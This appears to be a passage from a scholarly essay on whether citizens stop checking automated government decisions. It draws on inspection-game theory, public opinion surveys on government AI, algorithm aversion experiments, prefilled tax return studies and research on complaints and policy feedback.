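We have assumed so far that the error rate rises or falls for reasons unrelated to whether anyone is checking. This is about right for the software itself, because a program treats its millionth case exactly as it treated its first, whether or not anyone is watching. An official may get careless if she knows that nobody will look at her work, so one traditional reason for watching government disappears when software takes over her job.

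Even when it makes sense for citizens to stop checking, someone at the agency still has to enter the new benefit rates each year, test updates before they go live, and look into odd results. This work is expensive, and if the agency skips it, nobody outside will notice for a while.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compares deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to speed. People's choices don't affect the chance of rain, but they do affect the chance of meeting a police patrol, because the police prefer to patrol when people are speeding and to save the effort when they aren't. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent who reacts to your choices as part of nature. The name refers to the castaway, who thought he was alone on his island until he saw a footprint. Citizens who follow the checking rule above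 commit this fallacy if the agency looks after its software less carefully once people stop checking.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. In another invented example, maintaining software properly costs an agency €10 million a year. If the agency neglects the work and an inspection reveals this, it loses €50 million. An inspection costs the audit office €2 million, and the office values uncovering neglect at €20 million.

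Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the audit office always inspects, the agency will maintain the software, and inspecting wastes money. If the office stops, the agency can save €10 million by neglecting the work, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for each side to mix its choices in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. The agency gains from neglect only if the chance of an inspection is below 20 per cent, and the office gains from inspecting only if the chance of neglect is above 10 per cent. So the office inspects 20 per cent of the time, and the agency neglects the software 10 per cent of the time.

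If the agency's loss doubles to €100 million, neglect in the model stays at 10 per cent, though most people would expect it to fall. Inspections fall to 10 per cent instead, because less frequent inspections are now enough to keep the agency in check. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, cuts neglect to 5 per cent. Tsebelis concludes that changing the penalties changes how often the inspector looks, and that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's costs or rewards for inspecting. For government software, this suggests reducing the cost of finding faults before raising the fines.

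If an inspection cost more than €20 million, the office would never inspect and the agency would always neglect the work. Citizens are in nearly the same position as the office when checking a decision would cost them more than they could hope to recover.

Tsebelis argues that players can reach the stable outcome without being clever, as long as they compare how each choice turned out and switch to the better one. Drivers can do this because they find out quickly whether speeding gets them a ticket, but citizens who have stopped checking never see what a check would have found. When the agency sees that complaints have stopped, it can reduce its effort without citizens being able to tell. Nothing may then prompt them to start checking again, and neglect could go well beyond the level the model predicts.

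In an exchange the following year, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) disagreed about whether the model was too simple. William Bianco wanted the players to repeat the game, Peter Ordeshook thought that two players were too few and that the analysis contained technical errors, and Tsebelis defended the model. Both complaints about simplicity apply to government software. An agency deals with the same citizens every year and may maintain its software to protect its reputation, and ministers, suppliers and courts also have some influence.

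The evidence that penalties make no difference is also thin. Tsebelis relied on Daniel Nagin's 1978 review of crime research, which concluded that studies had not firmly established that penalties deter. That conclusion leaves open the possibility that they do. The more modest claim, that people who know they are unwatched may put in less effort, doesn't depend on the details of the model.

### Whether a few watchers are enough

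A reassuring reply to these concerns is that a society doesn't need everyone to check. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Siegel quotes, thought that in a well-governed state only a small fraction of people may devote much of their time to politics, since there are many other good ways to live. The journalist Walter Lippmann was gloomier. In 1927 he compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who knows that the play affects him but can't follow it.

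*Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment* (Prior, 2014) makes the most careful case that politicians will behave well without constant observation. They only need to believe that someone may find out what they have done and tell the voters before the next election. Prior borrows three conditions for this from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Information must reach the people watching government, these watchers must share the range of interests that other citizens have, and they must have an easy way to raise the alarm.

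Prior tested parts of this on American news audiences. As cable television and the internet spread, people who preferred entertainment gave up the news, while those he calls news junkies watched more of it. In 1980, the average household saw 11.4 minutes of the main evening news per weekday. By 2004, the audience for those programmes had halved, but cable news alone came to about 20 minutes a day. So the country probably consumed as much news as before, but fewer people consumed more of it.

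The news junkies were quite similar to everyone else in income, education and race, and they leaned no further to the left or right on average. But they were older and more partisan. Nearly 40 per cent of those who most preferred news identified strongly with a party, compared with 25 per cent of those who most preferred entertainment. Prior concludes that news junkies can stand in for other people when an official has clearly abused power or failed badly, but are less reliable on questions where people reasonably disagree.

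That sounds promising for automated decisions, because Democrats and Republicans can agree that an agency shouldn't miscalculate a benefit. But Prior's watchers are ordinary people who depend on journalists for information. Even someone who watches the news for three hours a day won't learn about a faulty benefit rule until a reporter covers it, and the reporter probably needs an affected claimant to come forward. People who check their own benefit letters are therefore the useful watchers for this kind of fault.

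The checking rule predicts that some citizens will keep checking. In the invented example, a check at an error rate of 2 per cent is worth €10, so anyone whose check costs less than that will continue. If a random 1 per cent of the population kept checking, about 800 of the 80,000 people with the child maintenance error would find it. Even if an error affected only 200 people, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them was checking.

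But the people who keep checking would not be a random selection. Those who find it easy are likely to be accountants, people who are good with forms, and people with a relative at the agency. A faulty rule affects whoever meets its conditions, who might be foster carers, seasonal workers or recent immigrants. Prior found that news junkies resemble the rest of the population, but he measured interest in news, which is easy to follow, while checking a benefit calculation takes skill and time. If the 80,000 people affected include hardly anyone who finds checking easy, the fault could last for years while the people who do check find nothing wrong with their own letters.

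Some of the reassurance also depends on officials knowing what they have to hide. A minister tempted to cut the testing budget may hold back because a failure could become public before the election. Fear of exposure can't make her correct a fault she doesn't know about, although it does give her a reason to look for one. That reason is stronger if an alarm would reach many voters. Prior warns that officials can ignore alarms they don't expect to spread, and 800 people who each think the agency made a mistake in their own case may never find out about one another.

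## What citizens know and believe about automated decisions

The citizens in the last example all believed that the software got 2 per cent of cases wrong. Real citizens seldom have an error rate in mind. Many don't know that software was involved in their case, and others know and dislike the idea. Neither group fits the claim that people stop watching because automated decisions seem reliable to them.

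### Who knows that software is involved

The most detailed figures on awareness come from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In late 2024 they asked 3,513 UK residents about eight uses of AI. The participants came from a randomly recruited panel, which makes the results more dependable than those of a poll of volunteers.

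Ninety per cent of respondents had heard of facial recognition in policing. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, the lowest figure for any of the eight uses. More people, 24 per cent, had heard of robotic care assistants, which are not yet part of everyday life. The two institutes had found much the same in 2022/23, although public services adopted more of this software between the two surveys.

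The 18 per cent may understate what people know. Much benefits software applies fixed rules, and someone may know that a computer works out her Universal Credit, a means-tested British benefit, without thinking of it as AI. The survey also covered the whole public, and claimants may know more than people who have never claimed. On the other hand, people can have heard of something and know little about it. The researchers did not ask people whether they had been through an AI benefits assessment, because they expected most to find it hard to say.

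The eight uses did not include tax, so there is no comparable figure for how many people know that software may have determined their tax bill.

People do worse when they have to think of an example unaided. In a poll of 1,000 UK adults, 75 per cent could not name any way in which the government uses AI, according to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*. Appian, which sells process automation, commissioned the poll for its 2026 report on the public sector, so the figure deserves some caution. It need not conflict with the 90 per cent for facial recognition, because many people who could not name a use would presumably have recognised police cameras if prompted. A person opening a letter from the council gets no such prompt, so the unaided figure may better reflect what she has in mind.

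### Trust and ignorance look alike

An agency can't tell a citizen who trusts its software from one who has never heard of it, since neither writes in. It could investigate why people don't check decisions by adding a sentence to a random half of its letters saying that software made the decision, then counting the queries from each half. If people don't check because they don't know about the software, the sentence should prompt some of them to look again. If they trust the software, it should probably change little and might even reassure them.

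The awareness figures limit how many people could have become less watchful because they think AI is reliable. If 18 per cent of people have heard that AI assesses benefits, at most 18 per cent can have relaxed because they think AI is good at it. Police facial recognition is the only government use in the survey known widely enough for this explanation to apply to most of the public.

However, people can get used to correct decisions without knowing what produces them. Someone whose housing benefit has been right every month for six years may stop reading the letters, whether a clerk or a program calculated it. A claimant who doesn't know that software has replaced the agency's officials will also keep relying on the officials' record, which is weak evidence of how well the software works.

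The first link requires people to think that the decisions are usually right, but not necessarily to know about the software. Hardly any surveys measure this belief.

### What people say when somebody asks

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) comes closest to describing public opinion internationally. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked people in 2025 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things. Confidence was highest for services better tailored to individual needs (43 per cent) and lower costs (42 per cent). It was lower for fair treatment (35 per cent), openness about where agencies use AI (34 per cent) and protection of personal information (32 per cent). People split almost evenly on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas.

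On average, 35 per cent of people were confident of none of the six outcomes, and 22 per cent were confident of five or six. In the United Kingdom and several other countries, more than 40 per cent were confident of none. These results are only limited evidence against the idea that reliable software has made citizens complacent, because getting decisions right was not one of the six outcomes and the question was about how agencies could use AI in future. Someone might expect benefits software to be opaque and to protect her data poorly, and still expect it to calculate payments correctly.

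The British survey covered errors more directly, by letting people pick benefits and concerns from a list. For AI in welfare, 39 per cent picked "less human error" as a benefit, and 66 per cent thought facial recognition would be more accurate than police officers at identifying wanted criminals and missing people. Overall, 91 per cent saw facial recognition in policing as beneficial and 39 per cent were concerned about it, whereas 47 per cent saw AI in welfare as beneficial and 59 per cent were concerned about it.

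The first link therefore fits policing fairly well and welfare badly. Even in policing, confidence is uneven. Fifty-seven per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents were concerned about facial recognition, and they worried more than the general public about false accusations. For welfare, 71 per cent of Black respondents were concerned, and people on low incomes viewed most uses of AI less favourably. If concern leads to watchfulness, the people who most need to watch government may be the least likely to stop. That is somewhat reassuring, although they often have less time and money to pursue a complaint.

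These opinions are easy to overinterpret. Since 59 per cent were concerned about AI in welfare and only 18 per cent had heard of it, at least 41 per cent must have been concerned about something they hadn't heard of before the survey. The OECD gives a similar warning about its own results, suggesting that many people's answers about AI reflect media stories or their general trust in government and technology. Up to a quarter of its respondents gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

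Opinion of AI in general has been getting worse. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 52 per cent of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. In the United States, the share of people who say AI makes them angry rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Neither result is about government decisions.

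People are much happier with the government services they use online. In the 2025/26 public engagement survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, 82 per cent of adults who used government digital services reported a positive experience. The most common problems were slow processes (16 per cent) and forgotten usernames or passwords (13 per cent), which are matters of convenience. A website can be quick and pleasant to use even when the program behind it applies the wrong allowance, and a satisfied user would have no way of knowing.

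This may best explain how scepticism and inattention can coexist. A person can tell a pollster that she distrusts AI in government and still accept whatever decision the benefits website gives her, because she thinks of AI as a frightening new technology and doesn't connect it with the form she filled in. In a poll for the innovation charity Nesta, 40 per cent of UK adults said they trust the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). We don't know how many of the other 60 per cent read their official letters more carefully as a result, and opinion surveys can't settle it.

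It also seems hard to change people's minds by describing good safeguards. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) covers a Belgian online experiment from 2023 in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better. In a Thai survey also covered by the review, trust in government AI depended largely on trust in government. Citizens may therefore have settled views of an agency's software before it makes any decisions about them.

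### Preferring algorithms, and giving up on them

Laboratory research on advice has produced two findings that seem to contradict each other. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg and colleagues later found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than from other people, which researchers call algorithm appreciation.

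Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from other people, in three online experiments with about 1,500 participants in total. Participants guessed how many people were in each photograph of a crowd. They then received a figure, supposedly from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and could revise their guess. Only the label differed, so any difference in the response had to come from what participants thought of the source.

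The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and changes her answer to 150 has moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight by about 0.11, and by about 0.04 more when the photograph was hard to count. In the second experiment, people showed a clear preference for the algorithm only on the hard photographs.

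All the advice in those two experiments was correct. In the third, half of it was twice the true number. People gave bad advice less weight whatever its source, but the drop was larger for the algorithm (about 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11), which is a mild form of aversion. This difference was smaller than the extra weight people gave advice labelled as the algorithm's, so on these estimates they still leaned slightly towards the algorithm even when its advice was bad.

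A minor result from the first experiment is more relevant to the worry about attention. As they went through the photographs, people who received the algorithm's advice became more confident in their own first guesses and spent less time on them than people who received the crowd's advice. The difference in time was small and barely statistically significant. But the advice was always right, so this is at least a hint that people put in less effort when they have a reliable program to help them.

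Whether people prefer an algorithm depends on the task. Bogert and colleagues note earlier evidence that people prefer humans for medical advice and for predicting how funny a joke will be. Their own experiments asked people to count heads, a task that has a correct answer and that most people would expect a computer to do well. Appreciation of algorithms shows up most clearly in people who haven't yet seen the algorithm fail, and aversion in people who have. The experiments found that people rely on algorithms more when the task is hard, but one earlier study found no such effect and another found the reverse.

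If citizens resemble these participants, they should start out fairly trusting of software that calculates a tax bill and less trusting of software that judges whether a parent is fit to look after a child. They should then lose trust in it when they see it make a mistake. But someone who gets one tax assessment a year may not see a mistake for a decade or more. Most citizens would therefore keep their initial trust for a long time, and it would take a well-publicised failure for many of them to lose it at once.

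Participants in the advice experiments could ignore the algorithm and go with their own guess, but a taxpayer who loses faith in the software can't ask for a different tax office. She has to act on her distrust in some other way, such as complaining or voting, which takes far more effort than changing a number on a screen. Seeing errors also doesn't always make people more careful, since early mistakes by the AI made no difference in the emissions experiment.

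### A budget drawn up by an algorithm

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich studied how people feel when an algorithm makes a decision that elected politicians would otherwise make. In April 2019, 572 members of an online panel read a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget, and all saw the same pie chart of the result. One group read that EU politicians made the decision, as they do now. Another read that an AI system made it alone, and the rest read that the system proposed a budget which politicians then passed.

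Participants indicated on five-point scales whether people like them could voice their opinions and influence the decision. This is close to perceived control, a citizen's sense that people like them can influence or reverse what government decides. Participants also indicated whether the process was fair, whether it would achieve the EU's goals and whether they accepted the decision.

The AI system acting alone did worse than the politicians on every measure. People thought the same budget less likely to achieve its goals when an algorithm had drawn it up. The researchers had expected the AI system to beat the politicians on results, because earlier work suggested that people see algorithms as accurate and objective. The AI system seems to have had no reputation for competence on a question this political.

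When politicians passed the system's proposal, people thought the arrangement as fair as the present one and accepted the decision just as readily, but they felt they had less influence over it. Their sense of influence was already very low when politicians decided alone, averaging 1.90 out of 5. So people may lose some sense of having a say without objecting to the decision, which would make the loss hard to detect from protests or complaints.

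The participants were unpaid volunteers, and nearly 60 per cent had a degree or similar qualification, so they don't represent Europeans in general. A continental budget is also very different from a benefit claim. The German survey behind *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence* found that people were sceptical about AI in politics overall, but those more committed to liberal democracy were less supportive only of its use in high-level politics. People may object to an algorithm that sets a country's priorities but not mind much if one applies a tax table.

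### Faster service and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied routine decisions and measured trust and perceived control in the same people. Their working paper starts from principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) and can't fully see what the agent does, as when a homeowner hires a builder or a parliament sets up an agency. Poor data or a badly chosen objective can lead software to produce something other than what the principal wanted, even though software has no interests of its own. The public is the ultimate principal because it lives with the results.

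The researchers identify three tensions that arise when government hands tasks to AI:

- **Assessability.** Officials and citizens may be unable to work out how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency.** Once an agency has let its experienced staff go, it may be unable to return to human decisions even if the system performs badly.
- **Contestability.** People may have no practical way to challenge a decision and get it changed.

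In a pattern called "failure by success", AI first makes services faster and cheaper, so people approve and government uses more of it. As its use spreads, the tensions it creates become more visible and harder to reverse. People then feel they have lost control, and the trust that came with the early gains fades.

To test part of this, the researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and analysed responses from 1,198 of them. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessments for bail. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions. One described officials doing the work by hand, another described AI doing it with clear benefits, and the other three included those benefits and a long passage about one of the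 tensions.

Describing AI and its benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's feeling of having lost control over government by 0.36 on a seven-point scale, from an average of 4.14. Both effects appeared in all three areas. People reacted similarly to the EU budget that politicians passed on an algorithm's advice.

The passages about the tensions had much larger effects. Trust fell below its level in the version with human officials. The feeling of lost control rose to 5.43 for both dependency and assessability, and to 5.36 for contestability. The share of people above that scale's midpoint rose from 45.4 per cent with human officials to 81.6 per cent with dependency. (The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share in the human version who wanted government to use more AI, so one of these figures may be an error.) After reading about any of the tensions,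 65.6 to 70.5 per cent of people wanted government to use less AI.

| What people read | Average feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, hard to reverse | 5.43 |

The wording of the descriptions probably accounts for some of this. In the tax version of the dependency passage, the agency has sacked its auditors, the AI has made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody left can find the cause. The contestability passage ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Both passages describe a system that has already failed, in the language of a hostile newspaper column. The results show that people react badly to vivid bad news about government AI, but a calm statement that appeals will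 take longer might have had a much smaller effect.

The modest rise in trust has a similar weakness, because it may be a response to speed and have little to do with AI. The human version described slow, tedious work with frequent delays, while the AI version described quick service at lower cost. No version described quick officials or a slow AI. One of the two questions measuring trust asked whether the government can be relied on for "quick and good decisions", so people who had just read about quick decisions had an obvious reason to agree.

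Speed can't so easily explain why the same description made people feel less in control. Handing the task to a machine seems to have bothered them even when everything was going well. The effect was small, though, and came from people imagining a system for a minute or two. Wuttke and colleagues note that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the participants, though chosen to match the population on sex, age and political affiliation, were not a random sample. The study also measured only what people said, and they had no chance to check, complain about or ignore a real decision.

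Even so, perceived control also affects whether people check, because the value of a check depends on the chance that a challenge succeeds as well as the chance of an error. Suppose a woman thinks the software gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong and that only 5 per cent of challenges succeed. If an error would cost her €1,000, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.05 × €1,000, or €5. She won't check if doing so costs €30, even though she trusts the software far less than a neighbour who thinks it gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong. Citizens who stop watching may therefore be trusting, unaware or resigned, and a fall in complaints would look the same in each case.

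"Failure by success" and the worry about complacency both begin with software that works well enough for people to approve of it, but they lead to different predictions. Wuttke and colleagues expect wider use to make the public more aware of the drawbacks, so that people eventually turn against the software. If people instead pay less attention as the software spreads, they may never learn about the drawbacks. The experiment can't show which prediction is right, because the researchers made participants aware of the drawbacks by having everyone read the passage, with the continue button disabled for 30 seconds.

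The British awareness survey gives limited and mixed evidence on this point. Between 2022/23 and late 2024, the share of people who had heard of AI in welfare assessments stayed low despite its wider use, while concern about it rose from 44 to 59 per cent. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the two samples differed, so some of that rise may not be real. If it is real, people have become more uneasy about automated welfare decisions without becoming more aware that government makes them.

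## What citizens do: complaints, appeals and participation

Opinion surveys can't show whether people who trust automated decisions complain less. Researchers would need records of what citizens did before and after an agency automated its decisions. No published study seems to have used such records to test whether reliable automated decisions lead people to complain, appeal or participate less. The nearest evidence comes from tax forms, surveys about hypothetical decisions, and older research on public services that didn't involve software.

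Researchers could run a direct test if an agency automated housing benefit in half of its districts a year before the rest. They could compare complaints per thousand decisions in the two halves, and check a sample of decisions by hand to see whether errors had fallen too. The agency would have to keep its letters and appeal forms the same, because a new website can reduce complaints on its own.

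Sweden might be a good place to try this, since its agencies have automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), automation made the agencies more efficient, but they did too little to control and follow up the decisions. If such weak oversight is common elsewhere, it may help explain why nobody has done the study.

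### Checking a form that somebody else filled in

The best evidence on whether people check the government's work comes from prefilled tax returns. The tax authority enters what it already knows, and the taxpayer is supposed to correct mistakes and add whatever is missing. As with an automated decision, she sees an answer that looks finished and has to decide whether to check it.

Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016), in *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, studied what happened when some Finnish taxpayers began to receive partly prefilled returns. These taxpayers claimed more of the deductions that the tax authority had entered for them, but they claimed less in deductions and reported less income on the items they had to enter themselves.

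The simplest explanation for why people reported less income and claimed fewer deductions is that they saw a mostly complete form and put less effort into the rest. Self-interest could explain the lower income but not the missing deductions, because leaving out a deduction costs the taxpayer money. Prefilled forms might also have made people more cautious by showing how much the authority knew about them. That could explain the fewer deductions, but cautious people should have reported more income.

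These were real taxpayers with their own money at stake, so this is stronger evidence than most of the laboratory work. It shows how people respond to a form that is mostly filled in for them, but not that they check less after years of correct forms, which is the worry about reliable automation.

Experiments have tested what people do when the prefilled figures are wrong. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, participants had to report their correct tax liability on different kinds of return. They did best when the prefilled figures were correct and next best when the form was blank. They did worse when the figures overstated the tax, even though that mistake was at their own expense, and worst when the figures understated it.

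The researchers also made some participants confirm that each figure was accurate, which helped only when the return overstated the tax. One likely reason is that people who would otherwise overpay benefit from a reminder to check the figures, while people who would underpay may have already noticed the mistake and kept quiet. Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, also found that real taxpayers complied significantly less when the prefilled figures were too low. They concluded that prefilling is worthwhile only if the tax authority's information is highly reliable.

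### When people know that the decision was wrong

The most direct evidence against the worry comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 5,000 people in the United States read two short stories. In one, a well-qualified applicant doesn't get a job. In the other, a state agency refuses unemployment benefit to an eligible person because the application looks fraudulent. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read that either an AI algorithm or human staff had assessed the application. Participants then rated the fairness of the process and said what they would do if it happened to them.

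They judged the algorithm much more harshly. About 70 per cent thought the benefit process unfair when an algorithm assessed the claim, compared with 42 per cent when officials did. For the job application, the figures were 65 and 23 per cent. The table shows how many of those who thought the process unfair said they would probably take each step. People could choose more than one, and some said both that they would probably do nothing and that they would probably complain.

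| Story and who decided | Do nothing | Complain or appeal | Sue | Join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, algorithm | 56.5% | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| Job, human staff | 56.7% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Benefit, algorithm | 23.8% | 87.2% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| Benefit, human staff | 32.6% | 79.8% | 41.0% | 55.8% |

In the benefit story, people were somewhat more willing to complain about the algorithm or join a class action, in which many people with the same grievance sue together. They were also less likely to do nothing. In the job story, the only statistically significant difference was in willingness to join a class action. Class actions seem well suited to software that repeats one mistake in thousands of cases. The Australian government faced one over an automated debt programme. *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) reports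 that the programme wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people.

The table may understate the difference because it leaves out everyone who thought the process was fair. Among everyone who read that an algorithm had refused the benefit, about 61 per cent both thought the process unfair and said they would probably complain or appeal, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that officials had refused it.

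This is good evidence that people wouldn't ignore a mistake just because a computer made it. But participants didn't have to discover the mistake, because they read in the story that the applicant was entitled to the benefit. Complacency is mostly a failure to notice mistakes, which the survey didn't test. Treyger and colleagues also replaced people who failed their attention checks, which was sensible but excluded the inattentive people most relevant to this concern.

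The job story suggests what happens when a mistake is harder to recognise. Nothing in it shows that the applicant should have got the job, and fewer than half of those who thought the process unfair said they would complain. For the algorithm, that share differs by nearly 40 percentage points between the stories, far more than any difference between algorithms and humans in the table. The stories differ in other ways too, since people may expect to be able to appeal against a benefit refusal but not a job rejection. Still, whether citizens complain probably depends more on whether they can see that something went wrong than on whether a human or an algorithm was responsible.

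The percentages are surely too high, because it takes almost no effort to say in a survey that you would appeal. Treyger and colleagues note that many people who have been wronged never take legal action, even where the law is fairly settled.

The survey also covered only bad outcomes, so it can't show how people would react after a long run of good ones. It does suggest that repeated bad experiences with algorithms make people more likely to see a decision as unfair. Among people who read that an algorithm had refused the benefit, 74 per cent thought this unfair if the job story had also involved an algorithm, compared with 65 per cent if it had involved humans. Treyger and colleagues think opinion may turn against these systems as more people face decisions they consider unfair. That would make citizens more watchful, if they find out about the mistakes.

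### When AI runs the discussion

Citizens also monitor government together, for instance in citizens' assemblies and public consultations. Governments have begun to consider using AI here too, to summarise what people say or keep the discussion polite. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany how they would feel about taking part.

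Each participant read about six of twelve tasks involved in running such a discussion. The researchers randomly assigned three of the six to AI and three to humans. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in joining a session run that way.

Interest was 0.30 points lower on average when AI did the task. This is a small effect, because answers varied widely between participants (average 3.95, standard deviation 1.98). Participants also expected AI to make the discussion worse, on a measure that included whether it would be fair and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

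The people who lost interest were the ones who disliked AI, so contentment can't explain this result. Those who thought AI brought large benefits and few risks were about as willing to join a discussion run by AI as one run by humans. Each extra point on the scale of perceived AI risk reduced interest in the AI-run discussion by a further 0.13 points relative to the human-run one.

If real behaviour follows the same pattern, automation could reduce participation by driving sceptics away. Sceptics may be the people a government most needs to hear from, since participants with less favourable views of AI caught more errors in the emissions experiment. A consultation run by AI might attract mainly people who are comfortable with it and may be less likely to spot its mistakes.

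In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, people objected most to AI that summarised contributions or organised arguments, which is where many researchers think it could help most. They had no particular objection to AI that checked facts. This is very weak evidence, but people do seem to care who handles what they have said, which might matter to an agency that automates its complaints line. Their dislike may fade with experience. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention earlier research in which people were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation, and suggest that the results may differ because their own participants only read about AI and never tried it.

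### Leaving, complaining or keeping quiet

The usual terms for how people respond when an organisation gets worse come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished leaving (exit) from staying and complaining (voice). Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

Being able to leave a poor service ("exit") can make people less likely to complain about it ("voice"). Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods by road and stopped complaining to the railway, while public money protected it from the loss of their business.

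A taxpayer can't switch to another tax office, so this theory suggests she should be more inclined to complain. But people with money can partly leave by paying an accountant to deal with the office for them. They no longer struggle with its website, and the office loses critics it might have listened to.

A right to have a human decide instead could have a similar effect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) treats an appeal against a hiring decision as voice and the right to opt out of AI assessment as exit. If a benefits agency offered such an opt-out, the claimants who were most dissatisfied and best at dealing with officials might take it. Complaints about the software would then fall even though it treated everyone else no better.

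The hiring study hypothesizes that applicants will value an appeal more when a human is already involved in the decision, because speaking up matters more when someone with authority can act on it. The study also allows for the opposite, that people want an appeal most when AI decides alone.

Hirschman thought that an organisation does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn it that something is wrong, and the inert ones keep it going while it recovers. This supports the idea that a society can manage with a few people watching government. But his argument assumes that the organisation hears the warning. Most of his inert customers would also have noticed a late train, and a wrong allowance is harder to detect.

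Later researchers looked at people who neither leave nor complain. William Lyons, David Lowery and Ruth Hoogland DeHoog surveyed residents of two Kentucky urban areas for *The Politics of Dissatisfaction* (1992), using a scheme that adds "neglect" to Hirschman's three responses. Loyal and neglectful residents both keep quiet, but loyal residents still have some confidence in city hall and expect things to improve, while neglectful ones have given up.

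Keith Dowding and Peter John divided voice into complaining about one's own service, voting, and acting with other people. Using British surveys, they found that dissatisfaction was more clearly associated with individual complaints than with collective action. People may therefore be quieter when services are good mainly because they have less to complain about, which is harmless. The worry about automation is justified only if people stay quiet after the service has got worse, and satisfaction surveys rarely test this.

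Elections offer some evidence of how people respond to good and bad performance. Oliver James and Peter John studied English local elections after central government began publishing ratings of councils. Ruling parties lost a substantial share of the vote in councils with the worst rating, but made no comparable gain in those with the best. Voters seem to have noticed failure and taken success for granted. They could do so because inspectors had checked the councils and published a simple result. The study therefore offers little evidence about how voters respond to failures that no inspector has found.

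Bad news about government can also discourage people from voting. In a field experiment in Mexico, Alberto Chong and colleagues gave voters information about corruption in their local government. Evidence of extensive corruption reduced turnout and support for both the ruling party and its challengers. Some people evidently concluded that voting was pointless, so poor performance doesn't reliably make citizens more active.

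Research on threats offers the best general support for the idea that calm makes people inattentive. According to *Free Falls, High Dives, and the Future of Democratic Accountability*, threats can prompt people to look for political information. Americans' knowledge of politics peaked in the turbulent 1960s, and they score higher on tests of it during presidential campaigns than during midterm elections. If this is right, people have little reason to look when government seems to run smoothly. But presidential campaigns also bring far more news coverage, so people may learn more then without feeling threatened or making any effort.

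### What dealing with an agency teaches people

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a government programme changes the political behaviour of the people it serves. For *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), one of the best-known studies of policy feedback, Joe Soss interviewed people in two American programmes. One gave cash to poor families with children, and its caseworkers had a lot of power over recipients. The other paid insurance benefits to disabled workers under more uniform rules.

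Many of the mothers on cash welfare had learned that complaining was useless or might make a caseworker treat them worse. They tended to assume the rest of government worked the same way. People on disability insurance were more likely to think the agency would listen. In national survey data, Soss found that welfare recipients voted less than otherwise similar people, but recipients of disability insurance did not.

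Soss couldn't assign people to programmes at random, and the two groups had different work histories, so some of the difference between them may have existed before they met a caseworker. Still, the interviews show how someone can watch an agency closely and say nothing. A mother who depends on her caseworker's goodwill has good reason to notice what the office does.

This research suggests that automation could either encourage or discourage complaints. Claimants may feel safer challenging software, which can't take offence, than challenging a caseworker they will have to face again. But if nobody at the agency can explain or change what the software decided, claimants may learn even more quickly that complaining is useless. A study comparing the same benefit before and after automation could show which effect is stronger.

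Suzanne Mettler studied people who don't realise they are dealing with government. In *The Submerged State* (2011), she described how much of American social policy works through tax breaks and private companies. In a 2008 survey, 60 per cent of people who had used the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. So did 44 per cent of people who had received Social Security retirement benefits, which come directly from the government.

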